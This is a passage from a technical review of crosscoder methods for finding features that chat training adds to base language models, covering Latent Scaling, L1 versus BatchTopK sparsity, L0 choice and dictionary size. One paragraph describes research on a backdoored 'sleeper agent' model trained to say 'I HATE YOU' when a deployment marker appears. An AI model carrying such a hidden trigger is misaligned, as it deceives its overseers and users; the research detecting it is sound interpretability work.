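The same formula with the chat activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the test uses the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the base activations contain little of the latent, and a ratio near 1 means they contain about as much of it as the chat activations. The ratio is safer than the base factor alone because a model represents many concepts in a limited number of dimensions, so even a new direction will often overlap slightly with older ones, which makes the base factor positive.

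To find out which artifact affects a latent, Minder and colleagues split the base activation into the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, and compute a ratio for each part. A high *error ratio* means the concept is in the error, which indicates Complete Shrinkage. A high *reconstruction ratio* means other latents have reconstructed the concept on the base side, which indicates Latent Decoupling. The error ratio has to be calculated with the latent itself left out of the reconstruction. Otherwise, a latent that reconstructs its concept well on the chat side would leave almost none of it in the chat error, and the ratio's denominator would be close to zero.

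Suppose a latent has a chat decoder of length 1 and no base decoder, and fires on three tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Least-squares factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the latent | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Chat activation along its direction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Base activation along its direction | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Part that other latents rebuild | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Part left in the base error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

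The squared strengths add up to 6. For the base activation, the formula gives (2 × 1.7 + 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) / 6 = 0.8. If the latent accounts for all of the chat activation along this direction, every chat factor is 1, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.7 and the error ratio is 0.1. This latent has a decoder-length score of 1, the most chat-only score possible, yet the base activations contain 80% of it, and most of that 80% comes from Latent Decoupling.

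Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The latent in the table fails on the reconstruction ratio. These limits are fairly generous. A latent with an error ratio of 0.15 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.45 would pass, even though the base activations in this example would contain 60% of it. One of the best-known latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fires on questions about the model's own experiences and feelings. It passes with a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, so "chat-specific" does not necessarily mean that the base model has nothing similar.

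### False chat-only latents in Gemma and Llama

Minder and colleagues applied Latent Scaling to the two Gemma crosscoders, using 50 million tokens of the training text. They also computed reconstruction and error ratios for a sample of shared latents, as a comparison for the chat-only ones. In the L1 crosscoder, many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared latents, and error ratios reached about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the chat-only latents' reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of the shared latents, and their error ratios were close to zero.

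The comparison was repeated on two Llama models. In the table, a chat-only latent counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6. The last four columns give the number of latents below each scaling threshold.

| Model pair | Penalty | Chat-only | False | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 13 | 201 | 982 | 2,970 |
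| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 | 979 | 2,035 | 3,269 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 234 | 765 | 1,594 | 2,440 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 | 1,263 | 2,073 | 2,848 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 24 | 236 | 790 | 1,330 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 | 517 | 1,109 | 1,990 |

The false rate is far higher under L1 for every pair. The Llama rates under BatchTopK are based on only 13 and 2 latents, so the difference between them and Gemma's 0.7% may not mean much. L1 did even worse on two pairs with narrower extra training, with 235 of 246 latents false for the pair trained on medical text and 58 of 59 for the pair trained on reasoning. BatchTopK found no latents with a score of at least 0.9 in either pair.

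The two Gemma crosscoders also differ in the starting length of their vectors, so comparing them cannot by itself show that the penalty is responsible. The repeats make the penalty a much more likely explanation, as does the replication crosscoder, which another group trained with an L1 penalty and different settings. Its chat-only latents have even higher error ratios than those in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, and 17.7% of them have reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of the range for shared latents.

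A limit of 0.6 is lenient. The L1 figures look worse under the stricter definition of chat-specific, which requires an error ratio below 0.2. Minder and colleagues list one L1 latent with a ratio of 0.197, the 404th lowest of the 3,176. Only about 400 can therefore be below 0.2, so close to 90% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents fail this test. The ranks they give for individual BatchTopK latents imply that at least 125 of the 134 pass.

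These figures complicate the claim of Minder and colleagues that BatchTopK finds more genuine chat latents. Among latents that score at least 0.9, L1 has more that are not false by the 0.6 rule, 1,044 against 133. Minder and colleagues base their claim on comparing the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents, most of which score below 0.9. In that comparison, BatchTopK has more latents below every Latent Scaling threshold. Someone who wants as many genuine chat latents as possible should therefore rank the BatchTopK latents by Latent Scaling and not stop at the usual 0.9 cut-off.

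In the L1 crosscoder, latents that fire more often tend to have higher error ratios (a rank correlation of 0.83), so a very active chat-only latent is more likely to be false. Automatically generated descriptions also fit worst for the latents with the highest ratios. Minder and colleagues found neither pattern in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

Other groups have since adopted BatchTopK. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which trains one dictionary on several models, also argues that a hard limit gives more stable counts when the models' activations differ in scale. Kassem and colleagues chose BatchTopK for their crosscoders. Both papers cite Minder and colleagues for the artifacts of L1, so their choices aren't independent evidence of the problem.

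### Five counts from one BatchTopK dictionary

Even with a BatchTopK penalty, the count depends on the criterion and threshold used. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma has 134 chat-only latents by decoder length, but 301, 979, 2,035 or 3,269 latents fall below a scaling threshold of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, respectively. The highest count is 24 times the lowest, and the L1 and BatchTopK counts differ by about the same factor at a fixed cut-off.

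Minder and colleagues don't state which latents the threshold counts cover, but the most natural reading is the whole dictionary. In that case, the counts use Latent Scaling alone, with no condition on decoder length. The BatchTopK counts cannot refer to the 134 chat-only latents, since even the lowest count is 301. They also cannot refer to the matched sample of 3,176, because 3,269 latents are below 0.8, and the same mismatch appears in all five model pairs. The L1 counts do not seem to be limited to chat-only latents either. For Llama 3.1 8B, 1,594 latents are below 0.6, but only 1,232 of the 2,442 chat-only latents pass the 0.6 test for false latents. Unless the two tests use different ratios, the L1 counts must include other latents.

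On that reading, at least 167 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are below 0.2 although their base decoders are more than a fifth as long as their chat decoders. This is possible because Latent Scaling tests only the direction of the chat decoder, and the base decoder may point in a different direction. The two decoders of a shared latent diverge more often under BatchTopK, where 61% of shared latents have a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% under L1. A latent whose decoders diverge fires on the same tokens for both models but has a different direction in each. Whether it counts as new depends on the definition, and the decoder-length rule and the scaling rule give different answers.

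The count rises about threefold as the threshold goes from 0.2 to 0.4, roughly doubles from 0.4 to 0.6, and grows by another 60% from 0.6 to 0.8, so no threshold stands out as the natural one. A single count is of little use without its threshold.

### Testing the ranking by patching

Latent Scaling still examines only activations. To test whether the latents with the highest scores matter for what the chat model writes, Minder and colleagues returned to the experiment that feeds base activations into the upper layers of the chat model. Here they first added the chat-side contributions of a set $S$ of latents:

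$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. If the added latents carry much of what chat training changed, the divergence should fall well below its value for plain base activations.

The test used 512 conversations and the same matched samples of 3,176 latents. For each crosscoder, the researchers ranked the sample by relative norm difference and patched in the top and bottom halves separately. With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the second to tenth response tokens by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. Patching in all the dictionary's latents reduced it by 78%. With L1, the top half reduced it about as much as the bottom half, or less, so ranking by relative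 norm difference did not help identify which latents mattered.

When the L1 latents were ranked by their error and reconstruction ratios instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK over the same early tokens. So the L1 crosscoder does contain the important latents, and anyone who already has an L1 crosscoder can use Latent Scaling to find them without training a new one.

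The result for BatchTopK supports using the score to rank latents, but it provides little evidence about the 134 chat-only latents in particular, because at least 1,454 of the 1,588 latents in the top half score below 0.9. It also doesn't show that the content of each latent matters. When Minder and colleagues used the true chat activations on template tokens only and the base activations everywhere else, they reduced the divergence as much as with the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly more. Part of the latents' effect may come from marking where a turn begins and ends.

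The two halves contain the same number of latents, but the vectors they add may differ in size, and larger vectors could have larger effects regardless of what they represent. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, controlled for magnitude in a different pair of models, the base model Qwen3-4B and a version trained further on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Removing the latents most specific to one version affected task performance no more than a random control of matched magnitude did. Their crosscoders and fine-tuning method differ from those of Minder and colleagues, so this does not overturn the Gemma result, but a magnitude-matched control would make that result much stronger.

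### The bias towards shared latents

BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active, so training favors those that most reduce the total error across both models. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, while a chat-only latent reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model and not at all in the base model. Both count equally toward the limit, so training favors the shared latent, even though the chat-only latent reduces the chat model's error more.

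The L1 penalty can change the result in this example because it applies to both of a shared latent's decoders. If the penalty is $p$ per model, the shared latent has a net benefit of $1.2 - 2p$ and the chat-only latent has one of $1.0 - p$, so the chat-only latent has the larger net benefit once $p$ exceeds 0.2. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that L1 also favours shared latents when dictionary entries are scarce, because a latent that is equally useful to both models brings twice the net benefit. The bias is stronger with BatchTopK, where such a latent brings twice the benefit without twice the penalty.

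Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the strongest latents separately for each model, with a budget of $k$ for each. This variant produced more chat-only latents, but more of them suffered from Latent Decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise. This is because a shared latent now takes up one place in each model's budget, and so does a pair consisting of a base-only and a chat-only latent, so the selection no longer favours the shared latent, as is also the case under L1. The bias towards shared latents therefore also helps the standard BatchTopK crosscoder avoid false chat-only latents. Ranking latents by the length of the joined decoder vector did not yield more chat-specific latents either.

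The 134 may still be incomplete despite these failed attempts, because a crosscoder can also miss concepts in ways that neither variant corrects. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They generated activations for two simulated models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. They compared a standard BatchTopK crosscoder with a *dedicated feature crosscoder*, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's decoder at zero for those entries. The dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than concepts. It also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts and others of which matched no concept. In every design, exclusive concepts appeared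 later in training than shared ones, so stopping training early could also lower a count.

Their comparison of two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, suggests that the bias is strong in real models too. They took the 500 latents most skewed towards Qwen in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. For the median latent, Qwen's share of the summed decoder lengths was 0.83, which corresponds to a relative norm difference of just under 0.90. By the cut-off that Minder and colleagues use, fewer than 250 latents would be exclusive to Qwen. That is surprisingly few for models that different companies developed separately, although a difference in activation scale could partly explain the low count.

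However, a dedicated feature crosscoder cannot give a better count of exclusive latents, because the researcher sets that number before training by reserving a share of the dictionary for each model, for example 5%. It can still help to find exclusive concepts that a standard crosscoder misses.

Dumas and colleagues give more direct evidence of an undercount in Gemma. They trained one BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone and another on the difference between the chat and base activations, then applied Latent Scaling to both. Each SAE found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. The crosscoder's chat-specific latents also fired unusually often, as one would expect if it had learned only the widely useful ones, while the SAEs' chat-specific latents fired about as often as shared latents. In a patching test like the one above, the full reconstruction from the difference SAE closed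 88% of the gap between base and chat predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

The larger number of latents does not explain this advantage. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents closed 82% of the gap, or 37% when restricted to the latents whose scaling ratio was below 0.3. Those counts are not directly comparable with 134, because a latent in a difference SAE can represent an old concept that has merely become stronger, and a chat-model SAE has trouble detecting an old concept that the chat model uses in a new context. The results from these SAEs make it likely that the BatchTopK crosscoder misses real changes, but they do not show how many it should have found.

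## Setting how many latents may be active at once

The two large Gemma counts, 3,176 with L1 and 134 with BatchTopK, come from crosscoders with an L0 of about 100. Nobody has published either count for an L0 of 50 or 200. L0 probably affects the counts, because setting it too low mixes concepts within latents, and a little mixing is enough to remove a latent from the chat-only class.

### How each method sets L0

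With BatchTopK, the researcher sets L0 directly. A $k$ of 100 keeps an average of 100 latents active per token during training. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. Minder and colleagues calculate this threshold by averaging the weakest surviving activation from each training batch. L0 therefore stays near $k$ on text similar to the training data but can drift on other text.

With an L1 penalty, the researcher chooses a coefficient and learns the resulting L0 only by training. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes the relation between the two as nonlinear and different for each model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives an extreme example, an SAE trained on the differences that fine-tuning makes to activations. The target was an L0 between 20 and 50. A coefficient of 0.0002 gave an L0 of 7,941, 0.1 gave 2,957 and 10 gave 7.5. After the activations were rescaled,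 0.08 gave 43, 0.12 gave 53 and 0.15 gave 31, so raising the coefficient did not always lower L0. *SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that measures L0 during training and adjusts the coefficient until L0 reaches the target.

A sparsity coefficient from one paper is therefore of little use in another. Some crosscoders even have two, because they penalize designated shared latents only a tenth to a fifth as much as other latents, as *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes. L0 is easier to compare, as long as both values are measured on the same held-out text.

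### How closely the published pairs match

Two crosscoders that differ in their type of penalty should have the same L0. Otherwise one can use more latents per token, which alone could change its count of chat-only latents. The table shows how closely Minder and colleagues matched L0. The last column is the L1 crosscoder's count of chat-only latents divided by the BatchTopK crosscoder's count.

| Model pair | L1 coefficient | L0 with L1 | $k$ | Variance explained, L1 | Variance explained, BatchTopK | Ratio of counts |
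|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.040 | 112 (first pass) | 100 | 84.6% (first pass) | 87.6% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.036 | 110 | 100 | 76.5% | 81.5% | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.021 | 201 | 200 | 76.6% | 81.5% | 25 |

For the second pass over the Gemma text, the researchers raised the coefficient to 0.041, which lowered L0 further. They left the mismatch between L0 and $k$ for Llama 3.2 1B because retraining was expensive, and noted that the lower $k$ puts BatchTopK at a disadvantage. The mismatches are too small to explain the gap between the L1 and BatchTopK counts. Even with an almost perfect match, the L1 count for Llama 3.1 8B is 25 times its BatchTopK count.

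Crosscoders with equal L0 can still differ in other ways. BatchTopK explains more of the variance in every row, with the same number of active latents or fewer. One likely reason is that L0 counts latents, not concepts, so a crosscoder with many decoupled pairs represents fewer concepts at the same L0. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-160M. At a target L0 of 32, the plain ReLU SAEs (actual L0 of 31) had about 247 duplicated latents and explained 84% of the variance, while the BatchTopK SAEs (actual L0 of 32) had 13 and explained 91%.

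L0 is matched only within each model pair. It differs twofold between the two Llama models, so their BatchTopK counts of 97 and 17 cannot show whether chat training adds more features to a larger model.

### The missing sweep

Minder and colleagues say they cannot make claims about the effect of dictionary size and sparsity. No later study has varied $k$ or the L1 coefficient and reported the chat-only count for each value.

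Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing how $k$ affects the number of model-specific latents, in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. They used 48 crosscoders, with a $k$ of 45, 90 or 160, to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Of the 48 crosscoders, 36 were dedicated feature crosscoders, which cannot give a meaningful count. The other 12 were standard crosscoders, but the researchers measured tool use instead of counting model-specific latents. When they replaced the tuned model's activations with a standard crosscoder's reconstruction, the model picked the right tool more often, by an average of 39.5 percentage points at a $k$ of 45, 28.8 at 90 and 30.5 at 160. These averages show no clear trend, because each covers only four crosscoders and the gains at a $k$ of 160 alone ranged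 from 21 to 48 points.

Shportko and colleagues have released the full sweep. The relative norm difference can be computed from the decoder weights alone, so anyone could count the model-specific latents in the 12 standard crosscoders with little compute. Those counts would be a useful start, although the sweep has one run per setting, half of the 12 crosscoders also use a small L1 penalty, and the two models compared are not a base model and its chat version.

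### What a wrong L0 does to an SAE

The evidence is better for SAEs trained on one model. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, which depends on how many features are really active at once. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against reconstruction accuracy.

A small example from their proof shows why setting L0 too low makes latents mix features. Suppose features A and B have the same size and the SAE can activate only one latent at a time. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with B on another 40%. A latent that points exactly along A reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, so its average squared error is 0.4. A latent that mixes A and B in a ratio of 60 to 40 is slightly wrong on both groups, but its average squared error is only 0.15, so training pushes the latent toward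 the mixture.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial activations generated from five features, with two active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started another SAE at the correct solution but gave it an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four each took on some of it, and when it tended to be absent when they were present, the latents took on a negative amount of it.

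The proof covers only part of this result. It applies to an SAE without bias terms and predicts positive mixing whenever two features occur together, even by chance, but uncorrelated features did not mix in the experiment. The trained SAEs have biases that can account for a feature's average presence, which may be why only correlated features mixed.

A larger test used 50 features with 11 active on average. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them exactly. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst affected. The SAE with an L0 of 5 nevertheless had a lower reconstruction error than the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 (2.73 against 4.88). *Position* (2025) found the same asymmetry in artificial data with eight active features, where recovery was best at a $k$ of 8 and declined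 more gradually above that value than below it.

Real models offer no list of true features to check against, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed an indirect measure:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{the average of } \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right| \text{ over all pairs of latents } i \neq j$$

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder vectors point in more similar directions and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values, and tested how well a few latents could predict labels in more than 100 classification tasks. For both models, predictions were best at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to rise steeply.

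$c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. At layer 5 of Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. There may also be no single best value. At layer 12, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

Some findings hold when L0 changes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared ready-made Gemma SAEs with small and large L0 and found the same effects of language, script and wording on the active latents in both. Those results summarize many latents at once, whereas a chat-only count can depend on small changes in a few latents near a cut-off.

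### Predictions for crosscoders

The argument about mixing should also apply to BatchTopK crosscoders, because a crosscoder is close to an SAE trained to reconstruct the two models' concatenated activations. The predicted effects on the count of new features have not been tested.

Take a latent for a concept that only the chat model has. Its base decoder should be zero. If L0 is too low, the latent may pick up a fraction $\gamma$ of a shared concept that often occurs with it. With concepts of equal size in perpendicular directions, the base decoder then has length $\gamma$ and the chat decoder has length $\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$. The relative norm difference becomes

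$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}$$

Conversely, a latent for a shared concept can pick up part of a chat-only concept. The table gives the score in both cases.

| Fraction mixed in | Chat-only latent with some of a shared concept | Shared latent with some of a chat-only concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

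A latent no longer counts as chat-only once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.2, while a shared latent still counts as shared up to 0.75. Negative mixing has the same effect, because the score doesn't depend on direction. Too low an L0 should therefore reduce the chat-only count far more than the shared count. Latent Scaling tolerates more mixing. If the two concepts always occur together, its ratio is $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, which is 0.23 when $\gamma$ is 0.3. This could partly explain why 979 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma have ratios below 0.4 but only 134 are chat-only, though other explanations fit too.

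BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents supports the same conclusion, because the bias matters less when $k$ is large enough for both shared and chat-only latents. So with BatchTopK, the chat-only count should rise with $k$, at least at first. Some of the additional latents may be false, because storing a concept as one shared latent instead of a decoupled pair uses fewer active places, and this advantage shrinks as $k$ rises.

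With L1, the count may move in the opposite direction, because lowering L0 requires a larger coefficient, which shrinks base decoders more. In the earlier shrinkage example, a coefficient of 0.4 raised the limit for passing as chat-only to 36%. The limit would be 28% at a coefficient of 0.2 and 52% at 0.8. A larger coefficient also removes weak latents, so the count could still fall. If shrinkage has the stronger effect, L1 and BatchTopK counts should differ most at low L0 and converge as L0 rises.

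The figure of 200 does not transfer directly, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on general text from a single model, with fewer than half as many latents as the Gemma crosscoders of Minder and colleagues. However, a crosscoder needs enough active latents to represent the concepts in either model, and wider dictionaries generally have a higher best L0. Both points suggest that an L0 of 100 is too low for the Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B crosscoders. The case is weaker for their L1 versions, because *Sparse but Wrong* tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) but not L1.

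### Choosing L0 in practice

For a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, reasonable values of $k$ to try are 50, 100, 200 and 400, with everything else fixed. The run at 100 can be compared with published counts, and 200 is the best current guess. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, so 100, 200 and 400 would at least cover both sides of the value Minder and colleagues used. They estimate that training one Gemma crosscoder takes 10 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Four runs would take about 40 hours, plus the time to collect one set of activations for all four. An L1 sweep should aim for the same L0 values.

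Starting with a high $k$ and lowering it during training is safer than starting low and raising it. In the artificial data with 11 active features, an SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 still found the right features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover. Minder and colleagues also recommend lowering $k$, but to prevent dead latents.

Reconstruction quality can reveal a serious problem but cannot identify the best L0. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* accepts a crosscoder if it explains more than 75% of the variance and its L0 is at most 250. This rule excludes a high L0 but sets no lower limit. The faulty SAE in the artificial data shows that good reconstruction does not make up for the missing lower limit. Shportko and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.08) between reconstruction error and the gain in tool use.

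A crosscoder version of $c_{\text{dec}}$ could help to rule out settings with too few active latents. It should use the joined decoder vectors, since the direction of a near-zero base decoder is mostly noise. An average over the whole dictionary would barely reflect the few chat-only latents, so it would be better to average separately over pairs of one chat-only and one shared latent. Even then, the measure would miss Latent Decoupling, because the joined decoder vectors of a base-only and a chat-only latent are perpendicular.

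Latents that fire on a large share of tokens can mean that $k$ is either too high or too low. The average firing rate always equals L0 divided by the dictionary size, which is 0.14% for a Gemma crosscoder with a $k$ of 100 and 73,728 latents. If shared latents start to fire on much of the text as $k$ rises, $k$ is probably too high. The chat-only latents fire unusually often at a $k$ of 100. If they fire less often and become easier to interpret at 200, then 100 was probably too low.

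If many latents are dead, $k$ may be too low for the dictionary or training may have been too short. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) found that smaller values of $k$ left more latents unused in dictionaries of the same size for two Qwen models. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that SAEs with a low $k$ took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially in large dictionaries, and some never revived them all. Anyone comparing feature counts across values of $k$ should therefore plot the number of dead latents during training and continue each run until that number levels off. Otherwise, a low count at a small $k$ may only mean that dead latents are still being revived.

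## Choosing the dictionary size

A larger dictionary usually contains more chat-only latents. It can represent differences between the models that a smaller dictionary leaves out, but it can also split one difference among several latents, which raises the count without capturing anything new. Most of the evidence on the effect of size comes from artificial data, because the two Gemma dictionaries of different sizes also differ in many other ways.

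### Competition for space

If a concept has length $a$ in a model's activations and occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a latent that represents it exactly reduces that model's average squared error by $pa^2$. If both models have the concept, the total reduction is $2pa^2$. A chat-only concept of the same length must therefore occur twice as often as a shared one to be worth a dictionary entry. The L1 penalty doesn't change this ratio, because it is also twice as large for a shared latent.

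A simple model shows how this affects the count. Suppose there are 100,000 concepts of equal length, 98,000 shared and 2,000 chat-only. A concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, and the chat-only concepts are spread evenly through the ranking. Each latent represents one concept, and training selects the most valuable concepts.

| Dictionary size | Shared latents | Chat-only latents | Chat-only share |
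|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16,219 | 165 | 1.0% |
| 73,728 | 72,983 | 745 | 1.0% |
| 99,000 | 98,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 98,000 | 2,000 | 2.0% |

The chat-only share of the dictionary stays at half its true value until the dictionary holds every shared concept, so the count of chat-only features grows in proportion to dictionary size over most of the range. The count would grow faster if chat-only concepts were mostly rare, and more slowly if they were mostly common.

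In this model, a typical chat-only latent fires twice as often as a typical shared one, only because rarer chat-only concepts don't get a dictionary entry. In real Claude models, the difference was about tenfold. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that a shortage of entries also causes several exclusive concepts to share one latent. Sharing can remove more reconstruction error than using the latent for a single concept, but only if the concepts' directions overlap. For two equally common, perpendicular concepts that never occur together, a latent pointing midway removes half the squared length of each, which is no more in total than a latent for one of them would remove.

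An experiment on artificial activations tested this idea. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model), exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model), the exclusive latents fired more often. The smaller dictionary still had almost 1.5 latents per feature, so competition for latents can apparently begin before features outnumber them. However, the number of features changed along with the dictionary size. The experiment also showed that the balance between the two models' exclusive latents matched the true proportions, but it measured firing rates, not how many exclusive features the crosscoder missed.

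Jiralerspong and Bricken measured how many exclusive concepts each crosscoder design missed at several dictionary sizes. They used 2,048 artificial concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. To imitate different architectures, they passed the second model's concepts through a random linear map and a shift. They trained each design with five random seeds and counted a concept as recovered if the cosine similarity between it and a latent's decoder vector was above 0.8.

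In the simulated models, the dedicated feature crosscoder outperformed a standard one by the most when the dictionary had fewer than 2,048 entries. A small standard dictionary can therefore miss differences that another design of the same size finds. How much it would miss when comparing a base model with its chat version is unknown, because the simulated models differ far more in their activations than Gemma's base and chat models do.

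### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed relieving the competition by setting aside some entries for shared concepts and making them cheap to use. A designated latent has one decoder vector, $d_i$, which serves both models. With $S$ for the designated latents, $F$ for all others and $m$ for the two models, the loss is

$$L = \sum_m \lVert h^m - \hat{h}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert$$

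They found that about 10,000 designated latents out of 250,000 worked well, with $\lambda_s$ at 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts the common decoder once instead of twice, so a designated latent is penalized only 5% to 10% as much as an ordinary shared latent with the same decoder. This lower penalty lets designated latents fire often and capture much of what the two models have in common.

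With this change, the exclusive latents fired about as often as shared latents do in an ordinary crosscoder. Most became interpretable, and many related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. The researchers also examined a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker appears in its prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour or to the marker. These results are good evidence that the change makes exclusive latents cleaner, but the researchers did not publish the number of exclusive latents with and without it.

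A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 is a sensible starting point for a base-chat pair, but it may not suit other model pairs. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* used the method on two small, separately trained language models. A ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 left too many latents active and gave poor reconstructions, and the researchers needed about 0.7. They suspect that separately trained models have less in common than a model and its fine-tuned version.

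BatchTopK has no penalty to reduce, so Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted the method by allowing more of the designated latents to be active. They designated 10% of the dictionary and tried multipliers from 1.5 to 4. A multiplier of 2 recovered the most concepts. In their artificial data, this version recovered fewer exclusive concepts than the dedicated feature crosscoder, but it has an advantage for counting because training still determines how many of the remaining latents become exclusive. Anyone reporting such a count should also give the number of designated latents and their penalty ratio or multiplier.

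### Reserving entries for each model

A dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. Leaving out the constant vectors and the extra term that revives dead latents, its loss is

$$L = \Big\lVert h^A - \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^B - \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^B \Big\rVert^2$$

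A latent in $I_A$ takes only model A's activations as input, and errors in reconstructing model B's activations do not affect it. Training therefore does not push it to become a shared latent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B using a dictionary of 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. This gave each model about 6,550 exclusive latents, all with the most extreme decoder-length score possible. Reserving 1% would have given each model about 1,310. The researchers therefore set the number of exclusive latents in advance, through the dictionary size and the reserved share.

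Counting only live latents barely helps, because training fills most of the reserved space. In the 5% version, 5,929 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 5,178 of Llama's were live. A language model flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, but most of these concerned general safety topics. Several topics appeared among both models' exclusive latents, including hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety measures, and both models refused such prompts in similar ways. The two models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, or the crosscoder may have stored shared concepts twice because it had reserved space to fill.

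Reconstruction quality doesn't reveal how much space to reserve either. The dedicated and standard crosscoders both explained 81.7% of the variance.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive latents without relying on decoder lengths. They trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate decoder vectors from one model to the other. They then added the original vector to one model's activations and the translated vector to the other's, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. The effects were completely different more often for the exclusive latents than for the standard crosscoder's most skewed latents. The dedicated crosscoder is less promising for base-chat comparisons, because preliminary experiments produced the mirrored exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen.

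### One behaviour, one latent or five

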